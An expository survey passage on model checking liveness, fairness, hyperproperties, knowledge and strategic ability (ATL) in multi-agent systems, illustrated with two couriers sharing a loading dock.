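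*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a simplified model of Estonian elections with voters, an election authority and a coercer who orders voters to abstain. The property was that a voter can avoid punishment only by obeying. The tool removes chosen variables directly from the description of each type of agent, so it never has to build the full set of states. With four voters and three candidates, the original model had 79 million states and took about 7 GB of memory to check. Removing the vote tally, the voters' chosen ways of voting, and the records of votes and punishments for all voters but one reduced this to 400,000 states and 45 MB. The property held when voters could vote only once. When they could vote again, the checker took less than a second to find a counterexample, in which a voter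 disobeys and avoids punishment.

The choice of variables to remove greatly affected the results. Removing only the tally and the turnout count did not reduce the number of states, presumably because both follow from votes that the model already records. Kim and colleagues see no easy way to automate the choice and recommend asking an expert on the system. Even their best abstraction only slowed the growth in the number of states. With one candidate, each additional voter multiplied that number by about 50 in the original model and by about 10 in the abstract one. The original model ran out of memory at five voters, while the abstract one could still handle seven.

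## How is a liveness property checked?

A waiting courier could always dock later, so a counterexample to the service requirement has to be an infinite run. A model checker can find one in finite time because, if a finite model violates an LTL formula, at least one of the violating runs is a lasso, which is a finite path followed by a loop repeated forever.

Suppose an awaited event never happens on some run. The model has finitely many states, so the run must return to a state it has already visited. Repeating the stretch between the two visits forever gives another run of the model. The event never happens on this run either, because every state in it also occurs in the first run. Biere, Artho and Schuppan point out in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (2002) that several model-checking algorithms depend on this observation.

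The couriers' original model has such a lasso. From (idle, idle), A starts waiting, and B then goes around this loop forever:

| State (A, B) | May A enter? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| (waiting, idle) | yes | B starts waiting |
| (waiting, waiting) | yes | B enters |
| (waiting, docked) | no | B leaves, back to the first row |

### From a formula to an automaton

*An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)* (Vardi and Wolper, 1986) gave a general method for finding such loops. It works because every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying the formula. The automaton accepts a run by passing through accepting nodes infinitely often.

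The checker starts by negating the formula, because it is looking for a run that violates it. For courier A, the negation of G(waiting(A) → F docked(A)) is

F(waiting(A) ∧ G ¬docked(A)),

meaning that at some moment A is waiting and from then on it never docks. An automaton with two nodes can recognize this. It can stay in the starting node whatever it reads. When it reads a state in which A is waiting, it may instead move to the second node, the only accepting one, and it can remain there only as long as A does not dock. Moving amounts to a guess that this wait will never end. If A docks after all, the automaton gets stuck, but it accepts the run if any possible guess succeeds.

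The automaton needs to guess. Vardi proves this for the similar formula FG p in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*. Suppose a deterministic automaton accepted exactly the runs on which p eventually holds forever. We could give it states with p until it reaches an accepting node, then one state without p, and keep repeating these two steps. It has finitely many nodes, so two of its visits to accepting nodes must be to the same node. Repeating what it read between those visits produces a run it accepts, although p fails infinitely often.

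Next, the checker combines the model with the automaton, as it did with the observers for safety properties. The product for the couriers has 11 reachable pairs. Eight pair the starting node with each of the reachable states, and three pair the accepting node with the states in which A is waiting. These last three pairs form a cycle, which is the loop in the table. In general, the formula fails exactly when the product has a reachable cycle that contains an accepting node.

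### Searching for an accepting cycle

A checker could run a separate search from every accepting pair to see whether it can get back to where it started, but in a large product this would repeat a great deal of work. Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues, in *Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties*, introduced a faster method, nested depth-first search:

```
outer(s):
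    mark s as seen by the outer search
    for each t one step from s:
        if the outer search has not seen t: outer(t)
    if s is accepting: inner(s, s)

inner(s, start):
    mark s as seen by the inner search
    for each t one step from s:
        if t = start: report a violation
        if the inner search has not seen t: inner(t, start)
```

The outer search explores everything reachable from an accepting pair before it starts the inner search there. The inner search keeps its marks on visited pairs from one starting point to the next, so the two searches together visit each pair at most twice.

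The marks can be kept between inner searches because the order of the searches prevents an earlier one from marking part of a cycle that a later one needs. Among the accepting pairs that lie on cycles, let f be the first from which an inner search starts, and suppose that an earlier inner search, from e, had marked part of f's cycle. Then e can reach f. But the outer search finished with e before f, which can happen only if it had reached e from some pair on the path from e to f. Then e would also lie on a cycle, and since its inner search started earlier, this contradicts the choice of f.

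To save memory, a checker can record each visited pair as a single bit, at an address computed from the pair. Two pairs may share an address, and the checker then wrongly treats the second one it reaches as already visited. Courcoubetis and colleagues showed that such collisions can make the checker miss a failing cycle but never report one that doesn't exist, so they regard the method with collisions as systematic debugging more than verification.

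### What LTL and CTL checking cost

The number of nodes in the automaton for an LTL formula of length n can be exponential in n. The check takes time proportional to the size of the model times 2 to a power that grows linearly with n. Vardi notes that researchers consider this running time reasonable because specifications are usually short. The problem is PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula.

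CTL model checking takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. In CTL, the service requirement for A is AG(waiting(A) → AF docked(A)), where the A before G and F means "on all possible futures". The checker works out the set of states in which each part of the formula is true. For AF docked(A), it starts with the two reachable states in which A is docked, and repeatedly adds any state whose possible next states are all already in the set. In the couriers' model it can add none. For example, B might enter from (waiting, waiting), which leads to (waiting, docked), and the only next state from there is (waiting, idle), which is not in the set. So AF docked(A) is false wherever A is waiting, and the requirement fails.

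CTL's advantage is smaller than it looks, because the size of the model usually matters far more than the length of the formula, and the model grows exponentially with the number of agents whether the formula is in CTL or LTL. Adding processors may not speed up CTL checking much. *Model Checking CTL Is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* finds that checking is hard to split into parallel tasks for nearly all the restricted versions of CTL it studies. LTL also has the practical advantage of expressing fairness assumptions within the formula, whereas a CTL checker has to handle them separately.

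### Weak and strong fairness

A fairness assumption may exclude the loop in which A waits forever. Two kinds are standard, and van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, write them in LTL in essentially this form:

- **Weak fairness:** FG possible → GF happens. If the step is possible at every moment from some point on, it happens infinitely often.
- **Strong fairness:** GF possible → GF happens. If the step is possible infinitely often, it happens infinitely often.

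A can enter in two of the loop's three states. Entry does not stay possible, because B docks once in every round, so weak fairness does not exclude the loop. Strong fairness does exclude it, because entry is possible infinitely often but never happens. Since this loop is the only way for A to wait forever in the model, the service requirement holds if entry is strongly fair. Van Glabbeek and Höfner give a similar example in which two programs share a lock and weak fairness is also not enough.

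A scheduler that gives every courier a turn in rotation guarantees weak fairness, because a step that stays possible will still be possible when the courier's turn comes. It does not guarantee strong fairness, because A's turn might always come when B is docked.

A first-come queue removes the need for strong fairness. If only the courier that arrived first may enter, A docks at most four steps after it starts waiting. In the slowest case B is ahead of A, so B enters, leaves and gets in line again before A enters. The two-courier model therefore needs no fairness assumption, but only because it soon reaches states in which just one step is possible. If we add a third vehicle that drives around the yard forever and never uses the dock, there are runs in which only that vehicle moves.

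Weak fairness for entering and leaving the dock excludes runs in which A waits forever. If B is ahead of A, B's entry stays possible until B enters, and its departure then stays possible until it leaves, so B eventually does both. A is then first in line. Its entry stays possible until it enters, because B can only join the line behind it, so A eventually docks.

### Can we assume that agents are fair?

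Engineers can build a fair scheduler, but an agent that makes its own choices may decline to act. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe Bob, who keeps phoning Alice. Each time, Alice can either answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. Under every established notion of fairness they survey, Alice eventually answers. Yet she may never be in the mood to talk to Bob, or may have broken up with him. *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) makes the same point with another example. If Alice can choose between two breakfasts every day, the usual fairness assumptions imply that she eventually has both, even if she is a vegetarian who would always pick jam.

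Van Glabbeek and Höfner conclude that fairness assumptions are justified only in exceptional situations. They give the example of a protocol that resends lost messages. Nobody could prove such a protocol correct without assuming that the channel will not fail forever, and anyone who refused to assume this would lose the chance to find other mistakes in the protocol.

They also prove a theorem that shows how strong a fairness assumption can be. If every individual step in a finite model is strongly fair, the system is certain to reach a given goal exactly when the goal is still reachable from every reachable state. This is because an infinite run of a finite model must visit some state s infinitely often. If the goal is n steps away from s, the first of those steps is possible infinitely often, so by strong fairness it happens infinitely often. The run therefore also visits a state n − 1 steps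 from the goal infinitely often, and repeating the argument leads to the goal.

Under this assumption, "B will dock" means only "B could always still dock", the weak notion that Lamport criticized in Keller's work. The property therefore holds in the couriers' model even if B has no parcels and would prefer to stay idle. The same conclusions follow if we give every step an unknown positive probability and ask what happens with probability 1. Positive probabilities may suit a noisy channel, but they don't suit an agent that has decided against a step, because it takes that step with probability zero.

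Even assuming strong fairness only for A's entry comes close to assuming the service requirement. The only thing left to prove is that the dock keeps becoming available to A. Proving this is still useful, because a protocol could fail to ensure it, but the result is weaker than it seems from the formula.

LTL and CTL build in an assumption that is easy to overlook. They normally consider only infinite runs, which amounts to assuming progress: the system does not stop while some step is possible. In (waiting, docked), the only possible step is for B to leave, so B leaves in every run that reaches this state. The model therefore excludes a courier that parks in the dock for good. To include one, the modeller would have to add a step in which B stays where it is. The service requirement would then fail unless the modeller also assumed that B's departure is fair.

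*Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) advocates proving liveness from assumptions weaker than fairness. One is justness, which strengthens the progress assumption by adding that unrelated activity elsewhere cannot delay a step forever. For example, if Alice and Bob phone each other endlessly in London, someone in Paris still gets to eat a croissant. Justness does not exclude the couriers' loop, because B keeps taking the dock that A needs. With a queue, justness is enough to ensure that A eventually enters, because B can join the line behind A only once, and after that nothing competes with A's entry.

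Justness still requires the assumption that A wants to enter. For autonomous agents, it therefore seems best to choose assumptions separately for each step. A courier's rules may require it to leave the dock after unloading but let it choose whether to start waiting. A proof can then assume fairness for leaving and state this as a condition of the result. Agreement protocols often depend on timing assumptions for a similar reason.

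### Turning liveness into safety

Tools for checking safety are generally more advanced than tools for checking liveness, so researchers have looked for ways to check liveness with safety tools. Biere and colleagues do this by modifying the model so that it can save a copy of its current state at any one point in a run. If the model later returns to the saved state, it has gone around a loop. An extra variable records whether the awaited event has happened so far. Checking liveness then becomes a safety check, a search for a bad state in which the saved state has recurred and the event has not happened.

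For the service requirement, the checker applies this method to the product of the model and the Büchi automaton, and records whether the run has passed through an accepting node since the saved state. In the couriers' case, the model can save the pair consisting of the state (waiting, idle) and the accepting node after one step, and it returns to that pair three steps later. Weak fairness is equivalent to requiring that infinitely often the step is either impossible or taken, so the checker needs only one more variable, which records whether this has occurred within the loop.

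The translation makes the model larger. If the original has r reachable states, the translated one can have up to 2r(r + 1), which is 144 for r = 8 and about two trillion for r = 1,000,000. This growth affects symbolic methods less, because the number of bits needed to describe a state only about doubles. Biere and colleagues tested the translation on the part of the FireWire standard in which connected devices elect a leader. For a correct model with four devices, checking took 1,376 seconds with the translation and 357 seconds with a conventional liveness check. With a bug in the model, the times were 644 and 205 seconds. Although slower in these tests, the translation finds a counterexample of minimal length.

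The FireWire check also needs a fairness assumption. When two devices compete to become leader, each chooses a short or a long wait, and they try again if they choose the same one. The assumption is that they eventually choose differently, which is reasonable for devices that choose at random.

The technique is still in use. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) translates C programs into circuits and uses a simplified version of the technique because many hardware model checkers do not support liveness properties directly. As a result, the loops that the model checker has to find can become substantially longer, which makes the problem harder than necessary.

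### Counting visits

Claessen and Sörensson's *A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts* presents k-liveness, an algorithm that avoids storing a copy of the state. It checks whether every run passes through accepting nodes at most k times, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each check is a safety check, because a run that exceeds the limit does so at a definite moment. If any check succeeds, no run passes through accepting nodes infinitely often, so the original liveness property holds.

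With the queue and only two couriers, k = 4 is enough because A never waits for more than four states in a row before it docks. No value of k is enough without the queue, since the loop can keep A waiting past any limit.

A suitable k always exists if the property holds in a finite model. If none existed, some run would pass through accepting nodes more times than the product has pairs. That run would visit the same accepting pair twice, and repeating the part between those visits would violate the property. In practice, k is often very small.

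Counting steps instead of visits would not work. A courier might, for example, stay idle for any length of time before it docks once and retires. From some point on, it will never be docked, but no fixed number of steps is sure to reach that point. The number of dockings, however, is never more than one.

If the property fails, k-liveness keeps raising the limit, so Claessen and Sörensson recommend running a separate search for counterexamples alongside it.

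A newer algorithm, rlive, does both jobs. *Avoiding the Shoals*, by Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, describes how it looks for a path to an accepting state, then for a path from there to another, and so on. If it meets the same accepting state twice, it has found a lasso. If it can get no further, the safety checker has produced an inductive invariant, which the paper calls a shoal. This is a set of states that no step leaves and that contains no further accepting state. No failing loop can pass through a shoal, so rlive avoids it from then on and backs up to try another route. In the paper's experiments, rlive solved more problems than the leading implementations of k-liveness and other algorithms of its kind, often in much less time. *Certifying rlive*, by Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), showed that the shoals also contain enough information to generate a proof that the theorem prover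 PVS can check.

Such certificates matter because a model checker can contain errors. In 2025, the Hardware Model Checking Competition brought back its liveness track, which reused 264 problems from 2017 and allowed one hour for each. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that the checker nuXmv solved 220 of them, finding 107 violations and 113 proofs, and that independent programs confirmed every answer. Super-prove, a winner of earlier competitions that the organizers ran for comparison, solved 182. These are good results on real circuit designs, but nuXmv was the only competitor in the track, while the corresponding safety track had six.

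### Ranking functions for infinite models

These algorithms depend on the model being finite. In an infinite model, a liveness property can fail without any lasso, for example because a number keeps rising and no state recurs. A property that holds can also be impossible to prove by counting. For example, if any number of couriers may be in line ahead of A, no fixed k covers every case.

A ranking function can still prove that A docks. Let A's rank be twice the number of couriers waiting ahead of it, plus one if the dock is occupied. The rank falls by one when the next courier enters, because the first part falls by two and the second rises by one, and it falls by one again when that courier leaves. New arrivals join the line behind A, so they do not change its rank. The rank is a natural number, so it cannot fall forever. Weak fairness ensures that entries and departures continue until the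 rank is 0, when the dock is free and A is next.

A ranking function used with a Büchi automaton for the negated formula must never rise, and must fall whenever the automaton passes through an accepting node, so the automaton cannot pass through accepting nodes infinitely often. Finding such a function is the hard part, and *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains a small neural network to do it. A solver then checks whether any step of the system violates these conditions. If one does, it becomes a new training example and the process repeats. If none does, the property is proved, and the proof depends on the solver's check rather than on how well the training went.

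*Neural Model Checking* applies this to hardware designs, which are finite but often too large to search easily. The method was very effective on a large set of benchmarks, but it is incomplete, so failing to find a ranking function does not show whether the property holds. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (2025) extends the approach to invariants so that it can cover both the safety part and the liveness part of any property.

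### Simplifications that hide or invent failures

Some shortcuts that work well for safety can give wrong results for liveness. The simplest is to replace "eventually" with "within k steps". If k is too small, the check fails even when the liveness property holds. With the queue and two couriers, "A docks within three steps" fails although A always docks within four. For a finite model without fairness assumptions, Biere and colleagues note that a k as large as the number of states is always enough for an event that must happen once. With fairness assumptions, no k may be large enough, since the third vehicle can circle the yard any number of times before A gets to move.

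A bounded search for lassos makes the opposite error and can miss a lasso that exists. The shortest lasso in the original model takes four steps, one to leave (idle, idle) and three to complete the loop, so a search limited to three steps misses it.

Abstraction can cause either problem. For example, the earlier program subtracts 1 from a number until it reaches 0. If the abstract model records only whether the number is positive, subtracting 1 may leave it positive, so the model contains a loop in which this happens forever. The checker then wrongly reports that the program might not terminate.

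Fairness assumptions can reverse the error, making a property that fails in the full model appear to hold in the abstract one. Suppose we simplify the couriers' original model by leaving out B. The abstract model allows A to enter whenever it is waiting, because B might not be docked. Weak fairness then forces A to enter eventually, and the service requirement appears to hold. In the full model, the requirement fails under weak fairness because B's dockings keep interrupting A's chance to enter. The abstract model's extra steps are harmless in a safety proof, but here they make the fairness assumption stronger.

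Replacing a program with a simpler equivalent one can also change whether a liveness property holds. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems (A Research Agenda)* (2017) gives two programs that virtually all process algebras (formal languages for describing communicating processes) treat as equivalent. Without a fairness assumption, however, only one of them is certain to eventually set a variable x to 1.

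## What changes when the property concerns an agent's choices, knowledge or abilities?

Safety and liveness are defined for properties that are sets of runs. A system has such a property if all its runs are in the set, so removing some of its runs can't make the property fail. But the truth of a statement about what agents could do, know or bring about on one run often depends on which other runs are possible, so removing those runs can change whether the statement is true.

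| Statement | Formula | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| It always remains possible for A to dock. | AG EF docked(A) | CTL |
| A knows that B is not docked. | K_A ¬docked(B) | epistemic logic |
| A can ensure delivery whatever B does. | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F delivered | ATL |

In CTL, A means "on all possible futures" and E means "on at least one". The formula AG EF docked(A) is true in the couriers' original model. Suppose we delete every step in which courier A enters the dock. Every run of the smaller system is also a run of the original, so any property that holds on every run of the original also holds on every run of the smaller system. But courier A can no longer dock, so AG EF docked(A) is now false. No LTL formula can express it, because an LTL formula is true of a system only when it holds on every run, and so would still be true after the deletion.

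### Safety and liveness for trees

The possible futures of a state form a tree, which branches wherever more than one step is possible. A CTL formula is true or false of such a tree, so the property it expresses is a set of trees. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) defines safety and liveness for these sets. This is difficult because a tree can have two kinds of prefix. A finite-depth prefix cuts off every branch by some fixed depth. A partial prefix must cut off at least one branch but may keep others at their full infinite length.

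Safety and liveness each come in two kinds. A property is universally safe if every tree that violates it has a bad finite-depth prefix, and existentially safe if every such tree has a bad partial prefix. A property is universally live if every finite-depth prefix can be extended to a tree that satisfies the property, and existentially live if every partial prefix can.

| Formula | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
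| AG ¬(docked(A) ∧ docked(B)) | Universally safe | A collision on any branch happens at some finite depth. |
| EG ¬docked(B) | Existentially safe | If B docks on every branch, cutting each branch just after B docks gives a bad prefix. |
| AF docked(A) | Universally live | After any finite depth, A can still dock on every branch. |
| EF docked(A) | Existentially live | A partial prefix has at least one cut branch, and A can still dock there. |

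EG ¬docked(B) means that in at least one possible future, B never docks. This property is not universally safe, because Manolios and Trefler let a state have infinitely many next states. B might then dock at depth 1 on one branch, depth 2 on another and so on, so that it docks on every branch but no single depth is enough to show this. In the couriers' model each state has only a few next states, so if B docks on every branch, some finite depth is enough to show it.

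AF docked(A) is not existentially live, because a partial prefix may contain a complete branch on which A waits forever, and adding to the other branches cannot make the property true. AG EF docked(A) is also universally but not existentially live, since a partial prefix may contain a complete branch after which A can never dock again.

Every property of trees is the intersection of a universal safety property and a universal liveness property. The same is true if both are existential, or if the safety property is existential and the liveness property universal. AF docked(A), however, is not the intersection of a universal safety property and an existential liveness property. Every finite-depth prefix can be extended to a tree that satisfies AF docked(A), so a universal safety property that contains AF docked(A) must contain all trees. The liveness property would then have to be AF docked(A)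 itself, which is not existentially live.

The topological description of safety also applies only partly here, because the union of two closed sets is always closed, but the union of two existentially safe properties need not be existentially safe. Manolios and Trefler therefore base their theorem on weaker assumptions than topology requires, and the original result for single runs follows as a special case.

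Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, attach a probability to each step in the tree and use finite-depth prefixes. A small change in wording can then change a property's class. "The probability of a collision is at most 1 percent" is a safety property, because in any violation, the probability of a collision within some finite depth already exceeds 1 percent. "The probability is less than 1 percent" is neither safety nor liveness. Suppose the first collision happens on the first visit with probability 0.5 percent, on the second with 0.25 percent, and so on, halving each time. The total is exactly 1 percent, which violates the requirement, but the total up to any finite depth is below 1 percent. "A eventually docks with probability at least one half" is a liveness property.

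These results cover systems in which every choice is random, so they apply to couriers that decide for themselves only if someone can assign probabilities to their decisions.

### What an agent knows

A model used to reason about knowledge must specify which states each agent can tell apart. In an interpreted system, each state combines the agents' local states, and an agent cannot tell two states apart if its local state is the same in both. The agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state that it cannot tell apart from the actual one.

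Suppose A's local state records only A's own situation. While A is waiting, B may be idle, waiting or docked, so A does not know whether the dock is free. Once A is docked, it knows that B is not docked, because (docked, docked) is unreachable. A knows this from the rules of the system, without looking at B. In the model where looking and entering are separate steps, (docked, docked) is reachable, so a docked A no longer knows that B is not docked, even on runs where no collision happens.

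Under this notion of knowledge, A "knows" whatever follows from its local state and the set of reachable states, even if A's program never works it out. Jamroga and Penczek note that the model usually represents the view of an outside observer, such as a designer, who sees everything.

Knowledge also depends on memory. Suppose A can see whether B is docked but cannot tell an idle B from a waiting one. If A's local state records only what it sees now, A never knows that B is idle. If A can count steps and remembers everything it has seen, an assumption logicians call perfect recall, it knows that B is idle just after seeing B leave the dock. If A is still waiting one step later and the dock is still empty, A knows that B has started waiting, because that was the only other possible step.

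Groups can have knowledge too. The robots with the carriage have distributed knowledge of its position, because they could work it out by pooling what they perceive. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the couriers' original model, exclusion is common knowledge because it is true in every reachable state.

If knowledge depends only on local states, a CTL checker needs one more operation. To find where A knows a fact, the checker takes the reachable states where the fact is false, adds every reachable state that A cannot distinguish from at least one of them, and removes all of these from the set of reachable states. It can then combine the result with temporal operators, as in AG(waiting(A) → EF K_A ¬docked(B)). Some logics of promises between agents also build on interpreted systems.

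### Keeping a secret from another agent

Secrecy is a property of a system's whole set of runs, not of single runs. Suppose A carries either a valuable or an ordinary parcel, and B should not be able to find out which by watching the dock. If A may enter at once or let B go first with either parcel, the system has four runs, and B learns nothing about the parcel from watching. Now remove two runs, so that A always enters at once with a valuable parcel and always lets B go first with an ordinary one. Both remaining runs were acceptable before, but B can now tell which parcel A carries by who enters first.

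*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) classifies such requirements as properties of sets of runs instead of single runs. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, each representing a system that the requirement allows. It is a safety hyperproperty if every system that violates it has a finite set of run prefixes that no allowed system can have. It is a liveness hyperproperty if every finite set of prefixes can be extended to an allowed system. Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

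Observational determinism is a strict form of secrecy and a safety hyperproperty. It requires any two runs that start out looking the same to B to look the same to B forever. Two prefixes are enough to show a violation, so ordinary methods can check the requirement by running two copies of the system side by side and searching for a pair of states that reveals a difference. The combined model is larger, with up to 64 pairs of states if the original has eight states. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same method works with k copies whenever some fixed number k of prefixes is always enough to show a violation. Some safety hyperproperties have no such k. One example is the requirement that a system that can split a secret into any number of shares must never output all the shares of any split.

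The couriers fail observational determinism for an innocent reason. What B sees depends on the order in which the couriers happen to move, even if that order has nothing to do with the parcel. Generalized noninterference allows for this. It requires that for any two runs there be a third that combines A's parcel from one with B's observations from the other. The logic HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced, adds "for all runs" and "for some run" to LTL. If "seen" stands for what B observes, the requirement is

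∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G((valuable_π ↔ valuable_π″) ∧ (seen_π′ ↔ seen_π″)),

where π, π′ and π″ are runs, valuable_π means that the parcel is valuable on run π, and ↔ means "if and only if". *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) points out that this is a liveness hyperproperty even though the part after the quantifiers is an ordinary safety formula. No finite set of prefixes can violate it for good, because the system might also have the runs that seem to be missing.

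For the same reason, removing runs can make generalized noninterference fail, as in the example with four runs. This undermines the usual argument for abstraction, since secrecy may hold in an abstract model only because the model has extra runs. Safety hyperproperties don't have this problem, since removing runs never makes them false.

Requirements that mix "for all" and "for some" are also harder to check. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), checking observational determinism takes only nondeterministic logarithmic space in the size of the model. Generalized noninterference switches once from "for all" to "for some", and checking it takes polynomial space. Each further switch adds an exponential to the space bound.

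Secrecy can also be stated as a lack of knowledge, using the formula AG ¬K_B valuable(A). B should have perfect recall here, because it might combine observations made at different times. HyperLTL and LTL with knowledge operators can each express properties that the other cannot. Finkbeiner describes an extension of HyperLTL that covers both.

### What an agent can bring about

AG EF docked(A) requires only that A could dock if everyone cooperated. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, call this collaborative possibility and contrast it with what an agent can achieve when others oppose it. In their example, people verifying a protocol for shared computer memory had used CTL to require that a processor never lose access to a memory cell, but the formula guaranteed only that the processors could cooperate to give it access. The authors introduced ATL to express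 the stronger requirement.

An ATL model is a game in which every agent chooses an action at each step, and the combination of actions determines the next state. A strategy is a rule that specifies an agent's action in every situation. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F delivered is true if agent A has a strategy that ensures delivery eventually happens, whatever the other agents do. The brackets can also contain a group. The operator is equivalent to CTL's E when the brackets contain all agents, and to CTL's A when they contain none.

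The couriers' model becomes a game if each courier chooses in every step whether to stay as it is or make its next move. An idle courier can start waiting, a waiting courier can enter if the other is not docked, and a docked courier can leave. Both move at the same moment, so two waiting couriers collide if both enter.

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F docked(A) means that A can make sure it docks at some point, and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩G ¬docked(A) means that B can keep A out forever. A checker evaluates both by repeatedly testing whether the agent named in the formula has a single action that leads into a given set of states whatever the other agent does.

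| Round | Where A can ensure docking | Where B can keep A out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the three states in which A is docked | the six states in which A is not docked |
| 1 | add (waiting, idle), (waiting, waiting) | remove (waiting, idle), (waiting, waiting) |
| 2 | add (idle, idle) | remove (idle, idle) |
| 3 | no change | no change |

For A, the checker starts with the states where the goal is already true and adds those from which A can guarantee reaching the set. For example, A can enter the dock from (waiting, waiting) no matter what B does. For B, the checker starts with all the states that are still acceptable and removes those from which B cannot guarantee staying in the set. This leaves (idle, waiting), (idle, docked) and (waiting, docked). From any of these, B can keep A out by occupying the dock and never leaving.

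Both computations end at a fixpoint, a set that another round would not change. Reaching something requires the least fixpoint, because each state must be added on the basis of a state added earlier, in a chain that leads back to the goal. Avoiding something requires the greatest fixpoint, because states may depend on one another in a circle, as when B is safe now because it will be safe in the next step, and so on forever.

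The rounds also give a deadline. From (idle, idle), A can be docked within two steps. In a finite game without fairness assumptions, an agent that can ensure it eventually reaches a goal can also ensure it does so within some fixed number of steps.

An agent may be able to ensure either of two properties but not both together. From (idle, idle), A can ensure that it docks, and it can ensure that there is no collision by entering only when B is idle. It cannot ensure both, because B may start waiting at the same moment as A. A must then either enter and risk a collision, or hold back and risk waiting forever.

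In the table, the states from which B can keep A out are exactly those from which A cannot ensure docking. But in games with simultaneous moves, one agent's inability to ensure an outcome doesn't always mean that the other can prevent it. In Jamroga and Penczek's game version of the carriage example, the carriage moves only if exactly one robot pushes. Robot 1 cannot ensure that the carriage stays where it is in the next step, because robot 2 might do the opposite. Robot 2 cannot ensure that the carriage moves, because robot 1 might do the same.

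An agent can also have an ability and never use it. A can ensure docking from (idle, idle) even if it chooses to stay idle forever, so a run in which A does nothing doesn't refute the claim that it has this ability.

### When agents see only part of the state

A strategy is of little use if the agent cannot tell when to apply it. Suppose again that A can see whether B is docked but cannot tell an idle B from a waiting one. From (waiting, idle), A can ensure that it docks without a collision by entering. But A cannot rule out that the state is (waiting, waiting), where entering might cause a collision, so it does not know that this strategy would work. Some definitions of ability require only that a working strategy exists, while others also require the agent to know that it works. Bulling and Jamroga prove that different notions of ability lead to logics with different valid formulas.

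On either view, an agent must choose the same action in situations that look the same to it. If agents also have perfect recall, the situations are whole histories, and no algorithm can decide in general whether an ATL formula is true. Alur and colleagues had announced this result from unpublished work by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea formally proved it in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

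For any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, one can build a finite game with three agents in which agents 1 and 2 can stay out of an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts. The third agent's choices determine which cell of the machine's tape a history represents. Histories for neighbouring cells look the same to agent 1 or agent 2, so that agent must act the same way in both. The game is designed so that this constraint makes the two agents carry information from cell to cell, and they can avoid the error state only by imitating the machine step by step. An algorithm that checks ATL properties of such games would therefore also decide whether any Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

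The goal in this proof is only an invariant, and the game has finitely many states, so a breadth-first search could check whether the error state is reachable. The problem becomes undecidable only when we must determine whether two partly informed agents can coordinate to avoid that state.

Some restrictions make the problem decidable. If each agent's choice depends only on its current local state, a finite game has finitely many strategies, and a checker can in principle try them all. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is also decidable with perfect recall if the agents' information is hierarchical, meaning the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything those below it see. This condition fits a chain of command better than two couriers who each see something the other misses.

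MCMAS, a model checker from Imperial College London, is one of the best-known tools for such questions. Users describe the agents as an interpreted system, and MCMAS uses binary decision diagrams to check formulas of CTL, epistemic logic and ATL. For knowledge, it assumes that agents remember only what their local states record. The complexity results below come from Jamroga and Penczek for knowledge, from Dima and Ţiplea for the last row, and from Alur and colleagues for the others. ATL* extends ATL by allowing any LTL formula after the brackets.

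| Problem | Cost in the size of the explicit model |
|---|---|
| Knowledge based on local states | polynomial time |
| ATL with full information | time proportional to model size times formula length |
| The same with weak fairness | polynomial time |
| The same with strong fairness | polynomial space |
| ATL* with full information | doubly exponential time |
| ATL with partial information and perfect recall | undecidable |

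The low complexity of model checking ATL with full information is somewhat misleading, because the size of a game includes every combination of actions. Ten agents with two actions each give 1,024 combinations in a single state. Alur and colleagues also note that even the one-step test can be much harder for ATL than for CTL when the checker works from a compact description of the system instead of an explicit list of states.

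### Strategies that an agent can drop

Standard ATL has a feature that matters for commitments. Consider the formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩G(idle(A) ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X waiting(A)),

which means that A can ensure that it is always idle and always able to start waiting in the next step. In standard ATL this is true whenever A is idle. A's strategy is to stay idle forever, but the inner ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ lets A choose a new strategy, so the old one no longer binds it. The same thing happens with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F delivered. A can satisfy this formula by always remaining able to deliver and never delivering.

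In *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga (2007) study variants in which an agent keeps the strategy it has chosen. The first formula is then false, because an agent whose strategy is to stay idle forever can never start to wait. The second is true only if A has a strategy that actually delivers.

Memory also matters when an agent is bound by its strategy, whereas in standard ATL with full information an agent gains nothing by remembering the past. Suppose that A, starting in (idle, idle), should stay idle for one step and then be able to start waiting: ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X(idle(A) ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X waiting(A)). If B stays idle too, the state after one step is again (idle, idle). A strategy based only on the current state would keep A idle again, so A needs to remember that it has already spent a step idle. A note on the paper by Ågotnes and colleagues restricts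 its complexity results for model checking to formulas in which "not" applies only to basic facts.

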